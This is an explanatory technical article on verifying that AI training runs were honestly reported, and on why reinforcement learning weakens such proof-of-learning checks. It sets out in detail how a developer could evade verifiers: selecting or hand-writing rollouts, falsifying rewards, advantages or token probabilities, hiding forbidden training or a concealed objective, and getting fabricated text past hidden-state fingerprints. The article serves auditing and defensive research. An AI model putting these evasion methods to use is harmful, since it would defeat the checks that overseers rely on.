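On average, the jump was largest at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained the text, and the memory then faded. Choi and colleagues saw this in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and in three Pythia models, whose developer, EleutherAI, had published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in larger models. It weakened towards the end of training, as the learning rate shrank, and had almost disappeared by the end in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights.

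The verifier can use the jumps to check that the run followed the order set by the seed. It computes the median jump over examples from the whole dataset, draws some examples from the segment in question, and counts how many have jumps above the median. If the checkpoint is unrelated to that segment, each example has a 50% chance of being above the median, so a count of 65 or more out of 100 would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The test identifies only which segment an example belongs to, so the verifier has to re-execute a segment to check the order within it.

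The test takes little computation because it needs only losses, which Choi and colleagues assume take a third as much computation as gradients. For each segment, the verifier computes losses for 1% of the segment's examples at two checkpoints, for an equal number of validation examples, and for an equal number of examples from the rest of the training data. The number of losses equals 4% of the segment's examples, so the test takes 1.3% of the computation of the original run. If the verifier also re-executes segments of an 18-segment run, each one adds another 5.6%.

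### What the tests caught on GPT-2

In the main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Training ran for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, just under one pass through the data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and then faked transcripts in several ways.

The glued transcript switched to a second training run after the ninth checkpoint. The distance between neighbouring checkpoints jumped there, as it does in the splice that Jia and colleagues described. The memorization test also detected the switch. A model in the middle of a real run still shows slight memorization of data from several segments back, but here that memorization stopped abruptly at the switch.

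To avoid the jump in distance, a forger can invent checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint and interpolated from there to the final weights. By spacing the invented checkpoints well, they could make the validation loss fall exactly as in a real run, so a verifier who checked only that curve would not have detected the forgery. But the invented checkpoints showed no extra memorization of their own segments, and a 1% sample of the data was enough to reveal this. An early version of the paper describes a countermeasure in which the forger briefly trains each invented checkpoint on its supposed segment, but this would move the weights a long way, which the verifier might notice.

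The verifier uses the jumps differently to detect skipped data. It first finds the range that holds the lowest tenth of the jumps among validation examples. Few examples from an honestly trained segment fall in that range, but skipped examples behave like validation examples, so about one in ten does. If 2% of a segment's examples fall in the range, the prover skipped at most about 20% of the segment. Choi and colleagues skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data and repeated the sampling with 20 random seeds. The test consistently separated honest segments from those with even a little data missing, but it gave no useful bound for the smallest Pythia model. Because the estimate is only an upper limit, a high value doesn't prove that data was skipped, and the verifier then has to re-execute the segment.

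The memorization test did not detect added data, because the verifier cannot measure the model's memory of texts the verifier does not know about. When Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% GitHub code to a single segment, the test results did not change. However, the weights moved noticeably further in that segment, and re-executing it gave a result clearly different from the reported checkpoint. A prover can escape both of these checks by adding a modest amount of data to a few segments. Spreading the additions over much of the run also removes the spike in weight movement, but a few randomly chosen re-executions will then probably hit an affected segment.

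Liu and Sharma (2026) later confirmed this weakness in *Training Witnesses*, finding that the memorization test could not reliably detect undeclared text. In their own scheme, the trainer's software records a hash of the batch and a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, and re-executes about 1% of the steps. The scheme caught added, removed and swapped data almost every time, at the amounts that would matter for planting harmful behaviour in a model. Recording slowed the training of a model with 2 billion weights by at most 19%. However, the practical version rests on the strong assumption that the trainer cannot forge or modify the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own machines.

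Choi and colleagues list further attacks that their protocol misses. A prover could add a few copyrighted works to the training data, or plant a backdoor with small direct edits to the weights. It might hide a large change by using a lower learning rate than it reports. Combinations of attacks might also defeat tests that catch each attack alone. Choi and colleagues call the protocol a first proposal. All their experiments used text that existed before the training run, so they don't show whether the memorization test works on reinforcement learning.

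### Data that does not exist yet

Choi and colleagues rule out the seed when the developer generates data during training, as they do for all online learning, in which data arrives during the run. The prover cannot hash a dataset that does not exist yet, so it cannot derive the seed. Shavit likewise writes that it is "not obvious" how to extend his commitment to this kind of reinforcement learning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also calls a randomized data order incompatible with online learning. Stronger cryptography does not remove the difficulty in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), whose protocol proves every training step mathematically but still requires the trainer to commit to the pool of examples first and draw batches from it with a shared seed.

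The pretraining of a model, on a fixed body of text, keeps its protection. The gap opens when reinforcement learning begins.

Choi and colleagues offer an extension that seems to close this gap. If a prover receives datasets $D_1, D_2, \ldots$ and trains on each before seeing the next, it can compute a new seed from each dataset and shuffle that dataset with it. They require only that each dataset be large enough that the prover cannot try all its possible orders. A batch of rollouts exists before the model trains on it, so a prover could apply the rule to every update. They do not work through that case, so the argument below, that the rule then protects almost nothing, is an inference from their construction.

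In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each batch of rollouts produces one update, which is a sum over the rollouts and so does not depend on their order. In the multiplication example, the four rollouts have 24 possible orders, and all 24 give the same new weights, apart from rounding. A forger therefore has no need to search for a favourable order, so it doesn't help that a batch of 1,000 rollouts has more than $10^{2567}$ orders and easily meets the requirement that nobody can try them all. Order matters in ordinary training because it determines which weights the model has when it processes each example, but here the model processes every example with the same weights, $W_{t-1}$.

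Some trainers split a batch of rollouts into several smaller updates, so the order of the rollouts has some effect, which depends on how far the weights move within the batch. For example, a single weight might start at 1 and be trained on two examples, one with gradient $w$, which pulls it towards 0, and one with gradient $w-3$, which pulls it towards 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight ends at 1.11 if the first example comes first and at 1.08 if it comes second. With a learning rate of 0.01, it ends at 1.0101 or 1.0098. The lower rate cuts the movement to about a tenth but the effect of the order to a hundredth. A forger who ignores the order and plans for the sum of the gradients will therefore land close to the target when the steps are small.

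A prover could make the order matter more by generating rollouts for hundreds of updates at once. The later updates would then train on texts from an outdated policy, so the prover would no longer be using the on-policy method it claims to use.

The larger problem is that the prover knows the weights before it commits to the data. With a fixed dataset, a forger who edits an example changes the weights that the model will have when it trains on that example. In reinforcement learning, $W_{t-1}$ depends only on earlier batches, and even an honest prover needs it to generate the rollouts for the next batch. A dishonest prover can therefore write candidate texts, compute the update that they would cause, revise them until the update suits it, and only then hash the batch. These revisions don't change $W_{t-1}$, so the prover avoids the circular dependence that defeats a forger working with a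 fixed dataset.

A public timestamp on each hash would not help, because it would show only that the prover fixed the batch before the update, which a dishonest prover also does. A record like Liu and Sharma's would not help either, because it can show that an update used certain texts but not that the policy wrote them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier check how the prover generated the data, to confirm that the method left no room for this kind of attack.

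## What changes when the prover generates the data

Reinforcement learning arguably weakens a proof-of-learning because of how the training data is generated. Re-execution tests whether given data produces a given update, but not where the data came from. When the data existed before the run, the prover's early commitment to it made up for this. Rollouts from the current policy depend on the current weights, so the prover cannot commit to them before the run starts. A verifier who relies on re-execution can therefore check at most that the policy could have generated a rollout.

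Each premise invites an objection, and the answers show how much freedom the prover gains.

### Re-execution and the source of a rollout

In the multiplication example, a prover could write the rollout that reaches 408 by hand and list it as the policy's own. Re-execution would still produce the reported weights, because the calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the text.

Suliman and colleagues found that, with fixed datasets, it is hard to fit false data to an update. Their forger had to match an update that other data had caused. In reinforcement learning, the prover can avoid this difficulty by writing the false rollouts first, training on them, and reporting exactly those texts. Re-execution then reproduces the update except for hardware noise, so even bit-for-bit repeatability would not expose the false rollouts.

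The verifier could also re-execute the generation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a prover might justify synthetic data by handing over the program that made it. For rollouts, that program is the checkpoint together with a random number generator. When the verifier reruns it, the rollouts will differ from even an honest prover's unless both parties use the same random numbers. Schemes designed for fixed data did not need to require this.

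Recent schemes still rely on the verifier knowing what the data should be. *SciCheck* (2026) checks training runs that scientists submit. The scientist publishes a hash of each epoch's checkpoints, and a random value that appears only afterwards determines which segments the verifier reruns. The verifier uses the data prescribed by the run's plan, or blueprint, so a segment trained on anything else fails. In *SEDULity* (2025), a proof-of-learning scheme for blockchains, the verifiers can download the training set while the prover is still working, and later recompute randomly chosen stages from it. When the policy generates the data, the verifier has no such dataset to compare it with.

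### What the early commitment provided

A commitment to a dataset doesn't show who wrote the data. A prover can fill a dataset with invented texts, hash it and begin training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that someone could design synthetic data maliciously, which might call for a further audit. So the verifier may seem to lose no assurance about the data's origin when the prover generates it through reinforcement learning.

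With a fixed dataset, the prover usually makes no claim about who wrote the texts. It claims that the model learned from them, and the verifier can read them and judge whether the rules allow them. Because the prover commits to the texts before it knows any weights, it cannot have fitted them to a particular checkpoint.

A developer who claims to have used reinforcement learning is also claiming that the policy drew the training texts at random and that only the stated reward determined which of them the training encouraged. Both parts matter, because the update formula assumes random draws from the policy. Unlike when the prover doesn't generate the data, the verifier needs evidence of where the texts came from. The commitment also no longer shows that the texts existed before the weights.

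### Why the rollouts cannot come first

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that reinforcement learning generates only part of its data during training. A prover can therefore still commit to the tasks, the grading program and the settings before the run, but not to the policy's answers, which don't exist yet.

Choi and colleagues' proposal to derive a new seed from each incoming batch does not help, because the prover already knows the weights when it hashes the batch. A more drastic remedy is to have the starting model generate every rollout before training begins, so that the prover can hash them like any other dataset. This would restore the old protection, but the training would no longer be on-policy. The survey calls this mismatch policy lag. A batch used at step $t$ has lag $k$ if the weights from step $t-k$ generated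 it. Here the lag would grow with every step, and by the thousandth the model would be training on text from a quite different model.

Importance weighting corrects for lag in principle, but it becomes unstable as the current policy drifts away from the source policy. If the current policy rates each token of a 1,000-token rollout just 1% more likely than the source policy did, the ratios multiply to about 21,000, and a few such rollouts can dominate a batch.

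A short lag keeps training close to on-policy but gives little protection. If the prover must commit to each batch five steps before using it, a forger knows the weights from five steps earlier. If the steps are small, a text that pushes those weights in some direction will push the later ones in nearly the same direction.

### What "could have written it" rules out

Taken literally, the last premise rules out nothing, because a language model gives every token some probability and so could write any text. In practice, a verifier would compute the probabilities and reject rollouts that the policy would almost never write. This is a stronger constraint than it sounds, because most tokens in a long honest rollout have high probability under the policy, while text from another source will probably contain many that don't.

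The constraint still leaves the prover two ways to cheat. One is to have the policy write many rollouts and report only those the prover likes. Each reported rollout is genuine, so it passes any test of whether the policy could have written it.

The other opening comes from honest training methods that mix policies within one text. In *RollVerify* (2026), the software stops generating as soon as enough rollouts are finished, updates the policy with them, and keeps the unfinished ones for the next round. It checks each unfinished text against the new policy, cuts off any ending that strays too far from it, and lets the new policy continue the text. One honest rollout can therefore contain stretches from several successive policies. A verifier that compares the whole text with a single checkpoint will find small discrepancies, and it needs the intermediate weights and a record of which policy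 wrote which stretch to explain them. Otherwise it has to accept a wider tolerance, which a dishonest prover can also use.

### Writing, selecting and weighting

A prover can interfere with an update by changing a rollout's text, by choosing which rollouts enter the sum, or by changing the advantages. Each leaves different evidence, so a check for one may miss the others.

In honest training, the update has a useful property. Write $s(x) = \nabla \log \pi(x)$ for the direction that makes text $x$ more likely, which statisticians call the score. Averaged over texts that the policy itself draws, the score is zero:

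$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(x) = \sum_x \nabla\pi(x) = \nabla \sum_x \pi(x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The last steps hold because the probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1, whatever the weights are. Raising the probability of some texts lowers that of others, and under honest sampling the pushes cancel on average. It follows that the expected contribution of a rollout is the covariance of its advantage and its score:

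$$\mathbb{E}[A\,s] = \operatorname{Cov}(A, s)$$

Honest training therefore moves the weights, on average, only in directions where the advantage and the score vary together. For instance, if rollouts that show their working tend to earn higher rewards, training makes the model show its working more often. If the reward is unrelated to some feature of the text, training changes that feature only through random drift.

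Suppose the policy in the multiplication example begins half its rollouts with a greeting, and the greeting does not affect whether the answer is right. If a single weight controls the greeting, its score is +0.5 for a rollout with a greeting and −0.5 for one without. Honest training does not change this weight on average, because the covariance between its score and the reward is zero.

Now let the prover discard some rollouts. It keeps right answers only if they have a greeting, and wrong answers only if they have none. On average it generates two rollouts for each one that it keeps, and the share of right answers stays at one in four. A typical group then has one right answer, with advantage +0.75 and score +0.5, and three wrong ones, each with advantage −0.25 and score −0.5. The greeting weight receives

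$$0.75 \times 0.5 + 3 \times (-0.25)(-0.5) = 0.75$$

so training now encourages the greeting. The policy wrote every text in the group, and every reward is correct. The prover created the covariance by choosing the sample.

The prover can get a similar effect from an honest sample by changing the advantages. Let $v$ be the direction in which the prover wants to move the weights. If it sets each rollout's advantage to $s \cdot v$, the amount by which that rollout pushes along $v$, the expected movement along $v$ is $\mathbb{E}[(s\cdot v)^2]$, which is positive unless $s \cdot v$ is zero for every text the policy can produce. This takes no extra generation, but it makes the rewards in the transcript false, and a verifier who can rerun the grading may notice.

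Changing the rewards slightly can be enough. GRPO, a common method for training language models by reinforcement learning, compares the rollouts in a group and divides by their spread. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026), which uses it to train a model to mark its own text, gives the formula

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}, \qquad \sigma_r = \sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2 + \varepsilon}$$

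for a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_i$ and average reward $\bar r$. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Take four rollouts that all earn 0.500. Their advantages are zero, and the group contributes nothing. If the prover reports 0.501 for one and 0.499 for another, the advantages become +1.41 and −1.41, as long as $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than a millionth. These are as large as the advantages in a group with real differences in quality. A program that checks a number leaves no room for such a change, but a reward from another neural network might, because its output can vary a little with the hardware.

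The same method lets the prover keep individual tokens from affecting training. For each token, the software computes the ratio $\rho$ of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the policy that generated it. GRPO limits the size of each update by clipping $\rho$ to a range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. In a rollout with a positive advantage, a token whose ratio is already above 1.2 adds nothing to the gradient. Suppose the policy being trained gives such a rollout's token a probability of 0.5. If the prover falsely reports that the generating policy gave it 0.4, the ratio is 1.25 and the token has no effect on the update. The prover could do this throughout an honestly generated text and train on only the parts it wanted. To catch this, the verifier has to recompute the reported probabilities, which again requires the weights used to generate each stretch of text.

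### The best of a hundred

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how far selection alone can push an update. For a chosen direction $v$, let $z$ be a rollout's contribution to the update along $v$, including the advantage, normalized to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under honest sampling. The model treats $z$ as normally distributed. This is reasonable for long rollouts, because their contribution is the sum of many small contributions from individual tokens, but it is less reliable for extreme values.

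If the batch has 100 honest rollouts, the sum of their contributions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Suppose the prover instead generates 100 candidates for each place in the batch and keeps the one with the largest $z$. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the sum shifts to about 251, or 25 honest standard deviations above the mean. Honest sampling would essentially never produce this. The prover has to generate 10,000 rollouts instead of 100.

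Smaller pools already have most of the effect:

| Candidates for each kept rollout | Average $z$ of the best | Shift of a 100-rollout batch, in honest standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 32.4 |

A prover can also leave the rollouts unchanged and falsify their pass marks, marking each one a success or a failure depending on which moves the sum the way it wants. This shifts the sum by about 8 standard deviations of the honest sum without generating any extra rollouts. To get the same shift by selecting rollouts, the prover would have to generate about three candidates for each one it keeps.

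A prover can generate even less extra data if it spreads the bias over many batches. Suppose it picks the better of two candidates for only ten of the 100 places in each batch and fills the rest honestly. This shifts one batch by 0.56 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. But a bias in a constant direction grows in proportion to the number of batches, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 batches, the total shift is 5.6 standard deviations, and the prover has generated only 10% more data than an honest one.

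Finding the best candidate is cheap as well. The prover does not need to compute a gradient for every candidate. It can make a second copy of the model, with weights moved slightly along $v$, and compare how likely each model finds the text:

$$\log \pi_{W + hv}(x) - \log \pi_W(x) \approx h\, v\cdot s(x)$$

Here $h$ is a small number that sets how far the copy's weights move. For rollouts with positive advantages, the prover keeps the text with the highest ratio of probability under the altered model to probability under the current one. For rollouts with negative advantages, it keeps the text with the lowest ratio. A prover who already has the model it wants can use that model in place of the altered one and keep the texts to which it assigns a higher probability than the current model does, though the formula is then only a rough guide.

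These figures concern a single direction, and a network has as many directions as weights. Suppose that a rollout's contribution varies equally and independently in a million directions. The random part of an honest batch's update then has a length of about $10 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 10{,}000$. A selected batch adds a push of only 251 along $v$, so its update still points almost entirely in random directions. The accumulated push would take about 1,600 steps to match the length of the accumulated randomness. Selection is therefore a good way to produce a steady drift in one direction, but a poor way to bring all the weights to particular values.

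### What still hinders the prover

Three practical obstacles limit the prover, and they weigh differently on writing and selecting.

Text is harder to adjust than images. The attacks by Zhang and colleagues altered images by tiny amounts, in directions that made the gradient smaller. Tokens can't be nudged this way, because token 5,000 is not a slightly larger version of token 4,999, and replacing one word can change the meaning of everything after it. This is a difference of degree, since pixels also take only whole values. The prover still has many options, but they are hard to search. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a rollout of 1,000 tokens has about 100 million variants that differ in a single token.

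The policy would plausibly write only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and training on these changes the weights less than training on other texts. To choose a token, the network computes a raw value for each one and converts these values into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw value is $1-p$, where $p$ is its probability. This gradient is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99% and 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1%. A hand-written rollout that steers the model strongly will therefore tend to contain unlikely tokens, which make it conspicuous.

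This also limits selection, because a policy that writes nearly the same answer every time gives the prover little to choose from. If a policy has a single weight that decides between two answers, and one answer has probability $p$, the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.43 when $p$ is 25% and 0.10 when $p$ is 99%. The best of 100 candidates may still be 2.5 standard deviations above average, but each standard deviation is less than a quarter as large. Selection is therefore most useful to the prover early in training and on open-ended tasks, where answers vary more.

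Selection also takes computing power, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a way to limit how much a prover can use. Inspectors would estimate how much computing a data centre had done, for example from power measurements, and check that the declared work accounted for it. If they could do this reliably, the prover would have no more computing power for a spoof than the declared run needed. Inspectors would then notice a hundredfold increase in generation, but they might miss a 10% increase, because the efficiency of AI chips varies widely between workloads and the estimates would have a large margin of error.

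This reasoning rests on the update formula, and experiments may turn out differently. A limited search found no published experiment that spoofs a reinforcement-learning transcript end to end. The nearest is *Hail to the Thief* (2025), which studies GRPO training spread over several computers that generate and share answers. A malicious participant could poison the training just by sharing crafted answers, so writing rollouts can influence a model in practice. Two defences prevented the attacks, in some cases every time, except for one that flooded the other participants with very long answers, which the defences could not distinguish from honest long ones. But this attacker wanted to corrupt other people's training, and did not have to account for a finished model or pass off the answers as random draws to a verifier with the checkpoints.

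### What a prover might want to hide

How useful these freedoms are depends on the prover's aim. Choi and colleagues list motives for falsifying a record of training data, most of which involve claiming work the prover never did or hiding work it did. With reinforcement learning, the prover could also try to hide what the training was for.

A thief who wants to pass off stolen weights as its own needs a transcript that ends at those weights. Selecting the generated data hardly helps, because it pushes the update in one direction and leaves the rest uncontrolled. Negative advantages let the thief reverse a step, but this helps only if the original step led away from the stolen weights. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, steps never led closer to the stolen weights, but that doesn't mean reversing them would. Most directions in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular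 to the direction of the stolen weights, and a step in such a direction ends up further away whether or not it is reversed.

Faking is easier for a developer with its own model. Choi and colleagues mention rules that would require a certain amount of safety training. To save money under such rules, a developer could have a small, cheap model write the rollouts and report them as the large model's. It could also give the large model tasks that it already solves every time. The rewards in each group would then be equal, so the advantages would be zero and the weights would not change. The transcript would be accurate even though the model had learned nothing. Tests of the rollouts' origin would not reveal this, so the verifier also has to examine the tasks.

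**Hiding extra training.** A developer who trains on forbidden data between two checkpoints risks failing when a verifier re-executes that segment. With reinforcement learning, the developer can instead train a separate copy of the model on the forbidden data and use that copy to write or choose the rollouts for the declared run. The declared model learns from these rollouts to behave more like the copy. Every declared update still reproduces, and the forbidden data does not appear in the record. It is an open question how much of a skill could be transferred this way, especially if the prover may only select among texts that the declared model writes itself.

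Selection also hides computing power used to generate data. Shavit gives the example of a rule that would limit a model's performance on certain tests if the model had received more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code. A prover that keeps the best of 100 candidates reports only 1% of the rollouts it generated. If the rule counts the computing power used for generation, the prover has understated that amount a hundredfold, even though every reported step is genuine.

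**Hiding the objective.** Selection suits this aim best. Suppose a developer says it trains a model to write programs and rewards those that pass a set of tests, but also wants the model to favour software from a company it owns. Among the programs that pass, it keeps mostly those that use this software, and among those that fail, mostly those that do not. As with the greeting, training then encourages the preference as well as correct code. A verifier who recomputes the probabilities finds that the model could have written every program. Rerunning the tests confirms every reward, and re-executing the updates reproduces the weights.

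Selection can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. If a behaviour appears in one rollout in 10,000, a pool of 100 candidates contains an example about 1% of the time. If the prover always keeps such an example, the kept rollouts show the behaviour about a hundred times as often as the model does. If training on them makes the behaviour more common, later pools will contain more examples to select. The prover could speed up the start by writing a few examples itself, but the verifier might notice texts that the model would hardly ever have written.

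## Testing whether a rollout could have come from the model

Generating rollouts usually takes more compute than the updates that follow, so some developers outsource this work. Because the outside contributors may cheat, engineers have built tests of whether a submitted text came from the right model. A verifier can also use these tests to audit a developer, but they give weaker evidence in an audit.

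*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-weight model on rollouts from anyone who offered a suitable computer. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes grail, a similar network that trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on mathematics problems. In both, the organizer's machines compute the updates and publish the new weights. Workers download the weights, generate rollouts, and return them with evidence of how they generated them. Other machines, called validators, check that evidence.

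### Untrusted workers and untrusted developers

A worker in such a network controls only the text it submits and the evidence attached to it. The trainer makes the weights, so the validators have the right ones from the start, and the network assigns the tasks and checks the reported rewards. The worker's usual motive for cheating is to save compute, because the network pays for rollouts and a smaller model produces them more cheaply. The organizers therefore only have to make cheating unprofitable. INTELLECT-2's design pays for valid batches, penalizes invalid ones, and lets the validators check a random sample that the worker cannot predict. Grail bans a worker for about two hours after a clear failure.

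A developer that has to account for its own training run supplies the checkpoint that the verifier would use for the test. It also chose the tasks and computed the updates. It may be willing to use more compute than an honest run needs, so a test that only makes cheating require more compute may not deter it.

In an audit, the same test therefore shows only that a rollout is plausible output of the checkpoint the developer reported, whereas in a network it shows that the rollout is plausible output of the policy. A developer could make almost any text pass by training a copy of the model on it and reporting the copy as the checkpoint. To rule this out, the verifier has to re-execute the updates that led to the checkpoint and check the earlier rollouts those updates used, continuing back to a checkpoint that the developer fixed before the reinforcement learning began.

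The verifier also needs the weights behind every batch of rollouts, but a transcript usually includes checkpoints only at intervals. Saving all the weights may take less storage than it seems. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights do not change in a typical step of reinforcement learning once they are rounded to bfloat16, the format the software usually uses to generate text. On grail, a file of the changed values averaged 108 megabytes, against 14 gigabytes for the full model of 7 billion weights, and the workers rebuilt the weights bit for bit. The files were meant to save bandwidth, but a prover could also archive them, which would take about 108 gigabytes for a thousand steps instead of 14 terabytes. The verifier could check rollouts with these rounded weights,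 but would still need the trainer's more precise copy to re-execute the updates.

### Commitments to hidden states

A language model processes text in layers. After the last layer, it has a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called the hidden state, from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. Different models produce different hidden states for the same text, so a record of these numbers is good evidence of which model processed it. The full record would be far too large to send. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposed a compact version, which INTELLECT-2 used.

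For every 32 tokens, the worker finds the 128 largest values in the final hidden states and encodes them, with their positions, as a polynomial. For example, if there were only two values, 5 at position 3 and 13 at position 7, the line $y = 2x - 1$ would pass through both points, so the worker could send 2 and −1 instead of two positions and two values. A polynomial with 128 coefficients can pass through 128 points in the same way. The encoding takes roughly 256 bytes for 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the size of the hidden states of a model with 4,096 numbers per token.

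Ong and colleagues call TOPLOC a locality-sensitive hash. Slightly different hidden states give slightly different values, so the validator can accept the small gaps caused by rounding differences between two GPUs. An ordinary hash wouldn't work here because the same rounding differences would change it completely.

To check the record, the validator runs the published weights once over the finished text. A model generates tokens one at a time, but it can process existing text at every position in parallel, which is called prefill. This pass gives the validator all the hidden states. In each stretch, the validator finds its own 128 largest values, evaluates the worker's polynomial at their positions, and accepts the stretch if the results are close enough to its own values.

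Jaghouar and colleagues write that this check can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, and that producing the record slowed the workers by only about 1%. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports a smaller advantage for an extended version, used when 1,253 GPUs wrote four million texts in three days. The median check took a twenty-fifth as much work as generating the text again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) says prefill usually processes three to five times more tokens per second than generation. The advantage is probably smaller when the generating server writes many texts at once, because it then wastes less of its capacity. At any of these rates, a verifier can check a sample of rollouts with little compute.

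The same four-million-text project reported 37 false alarms, a rate of 0.000925%, but not how many cheats the check missed. Sources disagree about how well it catches them. Jaghouar and colleagues write that the records reliably expose a quantized model, one whose weights have been rounded to fewer digits to save memory. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single acceptance threshold, meant to suit every model, fails to detect such small deviations. Their own fingerprint, which compresses the hidden state with a random projection, separated 4-bit quantization from honest runs almost perfectly after two tokens and needed 25 to 75% less data than earlier methods.

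In reinforcement learning, the deviation that a check must detect is even smaller. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight updates to the weights are hard to detect, and in the runs that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, more than 98% of the rounded weights were still identical after eight steps. A check with a generous threshold could therefore accept a rollout from an earlier checkpoint. This does little harm among honest parties, since the two policies are nearly the same, but it means that a record that passes does not establish exactly which checkpoint the worker used.

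### The grail proof

Grail uses a smaller record than TOPLOC, four bytes per token instead of eight. The worker and the validator each take the 32 numbers in a token's hidden state that are largest in absolute value and reduce them to a single number.

First, each value goes into one of 16 buckets for its sign, which gives a whole number $b_i$ between −15 and 15. The buckets are spaced logarithmically, so that they are narrow for small values and wide for large ones. A difference between 100 and 101 will seldom matter, while a difference between 1 and 2 might. This absorbs much of the rounding noise. Then the worker multiplies each bucket number by a random coefficient $r_i$ between −127 and 127, which both sides derive from shared public randomness, and adds up the products:

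$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{32} r_i\, b_i$$

The sum $s$ is the sketch. The validator picks 16 token positions, computes its own sketches there, and compares them with the worker's. If noise pushes one value into the next bucket, the sketch shifts by that value's coefficient, which is about 64 on average. The validator therefore accepts a difference of up to 50 near the start of a text and somewhat more later, because rounding errors build up along the text.

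Templar Research calculates the odds of forging such a record from the range of possible sketches. The largest is $32 \times 15 \times 127 = 60{,}960$ and the smallest is its negative, which makes 121,921 possible values. With a tolerance of 100 in each direction, the validator accepts 201 of them. A worker who guessed at random would have to succeed at all 16 positions:

$$\left(\frac{201}{121{,}921}\right)^{16} \approx 3 \times 10^{-45} \approx 2^{-148}$$

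This is the source of the claim that the proof provides about 148 bits of security. A common standard in cryptography is 128 bits.

The calculation treats all 121,921 values as equally likely, but a sum of 32 random terms tends to land near zero because positive and negative terms partly cancel. Even if every bucket number were 15 or −15, the standard deviation of the sketch would be only about 6,200. A worker who always answered 0 would then be right about 1.3% of the time instead of 0.16%, and the security would be about 100 bits. Smaller bucket numbers would reduce the security further. Nobody will guess 16 sketches at those odds, so the correction makes no practical difference.

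The calculation covers only a worker who guesses the bucket numbers without running the model. It does not apply to a worker who runs a closely related model, because that worker would get many of the numbers right, or to one who runs the correct model and doesn't need to guess.

### A correct forward pass on any text

A model can process text it didn't generate. If a prover writes the solution that ends in 408 by hand and runs the checkpoint over it once, the recorded hidden states are correct for that text and will match the validator's. Both TOPLOC and the grail proof would accept the rollout, although the policy sampled none of its tokens.

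Karvonen and colleagues distinguish reconstructability from generation authenticity. A record of hidden states establishes only reconstructability, meaning that some forward pass of the model on the text produces those states. It doesn't show that the model generated the text. Ong and colleagues leave sampling outside the scope of their method. Templar Research reports that workers on its live network exploited this gap by submitting texts that the required model had not written, or had written only in part.

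A record of hidden states deters a worker more than a developer. A worker might not want to run the large model at all, so a record that requires running it at least once removes part of the profit from cheating. A developer has the model anyway, and long after the run it can compute correct hidden states for every fabricated rollout with a fraction of the compute needed to generate an honest one. If the verifier has both the text and the checkpoint, the record adds almost nothing, since the verifier can compute the hidden states itself. The record would help only if the developer had published it during the run. It would then be evidence of which weights the developer had at that time, but not of what generated the text.

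### Tests on token probabilities

Both networks therefore also check the tokens. The validator's forward pass gives the probability the model assigns to each token the worker reported, and text from another source tends to contain more low-probability tokens.

INTELLECT-2's validators check the distribution of token probabilities in a rollout. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, the probabilities in an honest rollout cluster near 1 and become less common towards 0. If a smaller model wrote the text and the correct model only processed it afterwards, a second cluster appears near 0.

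A worker can save effort by ending a rollout early, so the network has a separate rule for endings. A rollout must either reach the maximum length or end with the special token that marks the end of a text, and the model must have given that token a probability above 0.1. This rule can reject honest rollouts and accept dishonest ones. If the policy gives the end token a probability of 0.02 at each of ten sentence breaks, about 18% of honest rollouts will stop at one of them, and the validators will reject them all. A dishonest worker can stop at the first place where the probability exceeds 0.1, even though the policy would usually have continued.

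Templar Research tried several summaries of the probabilities and found most of them too noisy or too sensitive to the task. The most useful was the 10th percentile, the value below which a tenth of the tokens fall, and the median helped in harder cases. In a 200-token rollout, the 10th percentile is roughly the 20th-lowest probability. If another source wrote 30 of the tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.001, the percentile drops to 0.001. If it wrote only five, the percentile hardly changes. Grail therefore applies the same test separately to the opening of the text. In a 30-token opening, the 10th percentile is about the third-lowest probability, so five tokens from another source are enough to lower it.

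Both versions would still miss five foreign tokens in the middle of a long rollout. A verifier could add a stricter test that flags any single token the model rates below $10^{-12}$. With a vocabulary of 100,000, such tokens have a combined probability of less than $10^{-7}$ at any position, so fewer than one honest 1,000-token rollout in 10,000 should contain one. Many developers also restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. If the stated procedure does this, any token outside the permitted set is suspect unless it is so close to the boundary that rounding could explain it.

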